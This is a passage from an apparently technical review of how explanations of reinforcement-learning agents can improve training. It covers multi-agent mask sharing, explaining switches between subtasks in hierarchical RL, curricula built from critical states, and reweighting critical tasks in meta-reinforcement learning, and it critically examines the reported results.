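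They tested the method on Connect 4, Pong, the card game DouDizhu, a simulated highway and a football task, training for 10 million steps on each. The table shows average final rewards for the first four, including those for versions of the method without sharing and without the gradually decreasing random exploration.

| Environment | Best other method | MAGIC-MASK | Without sharing | Without adaptive exploration |
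|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 32.1 | 31.4 |
| Pong | 21 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 21.0 |
| DouDizhu | 12 | 14 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Highway | 13 | 15 | 12.4 | 11.8 |

MAGIC-MASK also reached its target reward in Pong after about 1.3 million steps, compared with 1.5 million for a baseline similar to StateMask. In the highway task, it took 1.6 million steps, and the baseline took 2.0 million.

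The table suggests that sharing helps, but removing the adaptive exploration, which uses no explanation, lowered the reward slightly more in all four environments. Maliha and Hougen also did not try sharing randomly chosen states. These might help just as much, because agents that tell each other where they have been can avoid repeating work even if the mask is wrong.

There are also reasons to doubt the numbers. The highest possible score in standard Pong is 21, but MAGIC-MASK's average is 22.5, and Maliha and Hougen don't mention a different scoring system. They also compare final rewards with those of StateMask and EDGE, but these methods explain finished agents, and the paper doesn't say how they were used in training. Finally, each of the four other methods has exactly the same value in all four environments for the policy shift caused by random actions. This would be very unlikely if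 the shift had been measured separately in a board game, a card game, a video game and a driving task.

The text and table also disagree about fidelity. In the table, random actions at the selected steps lowered MAGIC-MASK's reward by 15 to 16 per cent, the largest drop of any method. Maliha and Hougen explain that a larger drop means a better explanation, but then write that MAGIC-MASK had the smallest drop.

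Even if its numbers were reliable, the study would provide little evidence about equilibria. In Pong, each agent plays in its own copy of the game, so the agents share information but never play against each other. Maliha and Hougen acknowledge that they don't examine adversarial teams in depth.

### Explaining a switch between subtasks

Hierarchical reinforcement learning usually has two levels. A high-level policy chooses a subtask, and a low-level policy carries it out. In an example from *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent in a building with four rooms has to fetch a key and reach a car. "Go to room 2" is a subtask. The doorways, the key and the car are useful subgoals, which are states the agent should reach on the way.

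An option is a formal version of a subtask. *Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations* (2018) defines an option by the states where it can start, a policy for carrying it out, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for fetching the key might start anywhere in the building and end when the agent holds the key. The high-level policy then chooses the next option.

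How understandable a hierarchical policy is depends on its design, although Saulières classifies such policies as inherently understandable. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* notes that options correspond to skills that people can name, while in systems where a manager sets goals for a worker, a goal may be an abstract list of numbers. Even a clear name only describes what the agent is doing. For example, the message "switched from fetching the key to reaching the car" doesn't explain why the agent switched.

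Suppose the agent heads for the car without the key. The termination condition may have ended the option of fetching the key too early. The high-level policy may have wrongly estimated that going to the car was worth more. Or the agent may have abandoned the key because its low-level policy can't pick it up. Each fault needs a different repair, so a useful explanation would have to include the old and new options, what triggered the switch, and the expected return of continuing compared with switching.

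*HiPER* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, already calculates something close to the last item. One critic estimates the value of continuing with the current subgoal, another estimates values at the points where the agent chooses a new one, and a "switching advantage" scores the choice between keeping and ending the subgoal. In a simplified example, if continuing to look for the key has a value of 0.4 and choosing a new subgoal has a value of 0.7, the advantage of switching is 0.3. HiPER uses this number for training, but a developer couldn't tell from it which fact made the difference. They could find out by changing one fact at a time, such as by putting the key back in the room and checking whether the agent still leaves for the car.

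*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the trigger readable from the start. It represents a task as a diagram whose arrows carry logical formulas, such as "the agent has the key". For each arrow, the agent learns an option that tries to make the formula true. Because the diagram is part of the policy, this approach doesn't help with an existing agent that lacks one. *Are We On The Same Page?* (2020) uses options to explain plans to people who work with a robot. Its two levels cover intentions and single actions, and the explanations are meant to inform the human teammate, not to speed up the robot's learning.

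The closest experiment on faster learning is in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025). Their program learns a graph of which subgoals make others possible; for example, getting the key makes it possible to use the car. It then focuses the agent's exploration on the subgoals that matter most for the final goal, instead of choosing subgoals at random as a simpler method would. Khorasani and colleagues report that this takes significantly less training than existing methods, and they support the result with a theoretical analysis for some types of graph.

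This supports the survey's idea that a clearer view of subtasks can speed up learning with sparse rewards. But the graph describes the task, not the agent's decisions, so it wouldn't show that an agent abandons the key too early. A direct test would start with a trained hierarchical agent that often fails. An explainer would identify the switch between subtasks that lowers return the most, and the agent would practise only that switch. Another copy of the agent would get the same amount of practice on a randomly chosen switch.

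### Ordering practice

A curriculum changes what an agent practises as it learns. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a new distribution of starting states and goals in each round of training, while the rules and rewards of the environment stay the same. A start-state curriculum keeps the goal fixed and changes only where episodes begin.

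RICE comes close to this, although it doesn't order the critical states by difficulty. It compared critical states with random ones, and the critical states clearly helped in three applied tasks but not much with robots. This comparison is the best evidence for the survey's third proposal.

A developer could build a curriculum by working backwards. Suppose a mask finds two decisive moments on a driving route, a junction at step 40 and a lane change at step 80. The agent could practise from step 80 until it usually succeeds, then from step 40, and finally from the beginning. Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning also works backwards, but this approach would let the agent skip long stretches in which nothing important happens.

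Other recent curricula achieve something similar without an explainer. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) chooses where a robot's episodes begin from its recorded success rate on each subtask. *Autonomous Curriculum Design via Relative Entropy Based Task Modifications* (2025) moves the start closer to states that the agent is struggling to learn. Unlike a mask, these signals show what the agent has already mastered, and a success rate takes much less computation to obtain. To be worth training, a mask would have to beat a success-based curriculum with the same total number of simulator steps, including those used to train the mask. RICE's experiments didn't include this comparison.

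### Critical training tasks

Liu and Zhu apply the idea to whole tasks in *Leveraging Explanation to Improve Generalization of Meta Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one with little practice. In MAML, a standard method, an inner loop adapts the policy to each task and an outer loop adjusts the shared starting policy so that the adapted policies do well. The results are often uneven. For example, a drone may adapt quickly to most destinations but fail to reach a few.

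Liu and Zhu's method, XMRL, first finds the tasks to which the trained agent adapts poorly. It then gives each training task a weight ω and looks for the weights that would help most with the poor tasks:

maximise L(θ*) over ω, where θ* maximises ω₁J₁(θ) + ω₂J₂(θ) + …

Here θ is the starting policy, Jᵢ is the return on training task i after adaptation, and L is the performance on the poor tasks. The explanation is a list of the critical training tasks, which are those with the largest weights.

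XMRL next creates new practice situations by blending pairs of states from a critical task:

new state = λ · s + (1 − λ) · s′

If the drone was at (2, 4) and later at (6, 8), λ = 0.25 gives a new starting point at (5, 7). Earlier methods draw λ from a fixed distribution, but XMRL learns the distribution. It aims to maximise the conditional mutual information between the policy's weights and the blended tasks, given the original critical tasks. This is roughly how much extra information about the critical tasks the weights contain because of the blending. Liu and Zhu use this quantity to define what it means for the agent to "pay more attention" to a task.

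A network that stores more information doesn't necessarily behave better, since it can also store useless details. Liu and Zhu prove that generalisation improves after the blending, but according to PaperNotes, a website that summarises research papers, the proof assumes MAML and a simple type of policy. Blending can also produce impossible states, such as a point inside a wall between two rooms.

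These results for Liu and Zhu's experiments come from PaperNotes. "Fixed blending" uses a predetermined distribution for λ, and the other two methods reweight the training tasks or discourage overfitting.

| Method | Drone (success rate) | Stock trading (reward) | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.87 | 359 | −68.9 | 100.6 |
| Task weighting | 0.87 | 362 | −65.1 | 99.9 |
| Fixed blending | 0.91 | 389 | −63.5 | 106.4 |
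| Regularisation | 0.91 | 363 | −61.2 | 104.2 |
| XMRL | 0.97 | 421 | −44.7 | 119.2 |

XMRL's lead over every other method is larger than the standard deviations. Most of the improvement came on the poor tasks, which it was meant to repair. The drone's success rate rose from 0.55 to 0.93 on poor tasks and from 0.95 to 0.98 on the others. In stock trading, the reward rose from 71 to 381 on poor tasks and stayed at 431 on the rest, although performance fell slightly on 5 per cent of tasks.

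Fixed blending achieved between 22 and 48 per cent of XMRL's gain without identifying critical tasks. The rest can't all be credited to the explanation, because XMRL also learns how to blend. XMRL worked best when about 10 per cent of the training tasks counted as critical, or 30 per cent in stock trading, and counting more tasks as critical reduced the benefit, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters. Applying the learned blending to randomly chosen tasks would measure the explanation's contribution more directly.

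The critical tasks were those whose goals were closest to the goals of the poor tasks, so a developer could perhaps find them more simply by measuring distances on a map. This would be harder in stock trading, where similarity between tasks is less obvious.

Emphasising a few tasks can also do harm. In a simple navigation problem, *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) found that training evenly across all tasks consistently beat training on a biased selection. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that even a slight shift in the training goals could ruin an agent's ability to adapt to other goals. XMRL largely avoided this harm in the reported tests, but it is designed for new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that real agents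 will probably also meet tasks outside that distribution, and the training set may contain no similar tasks to practise.
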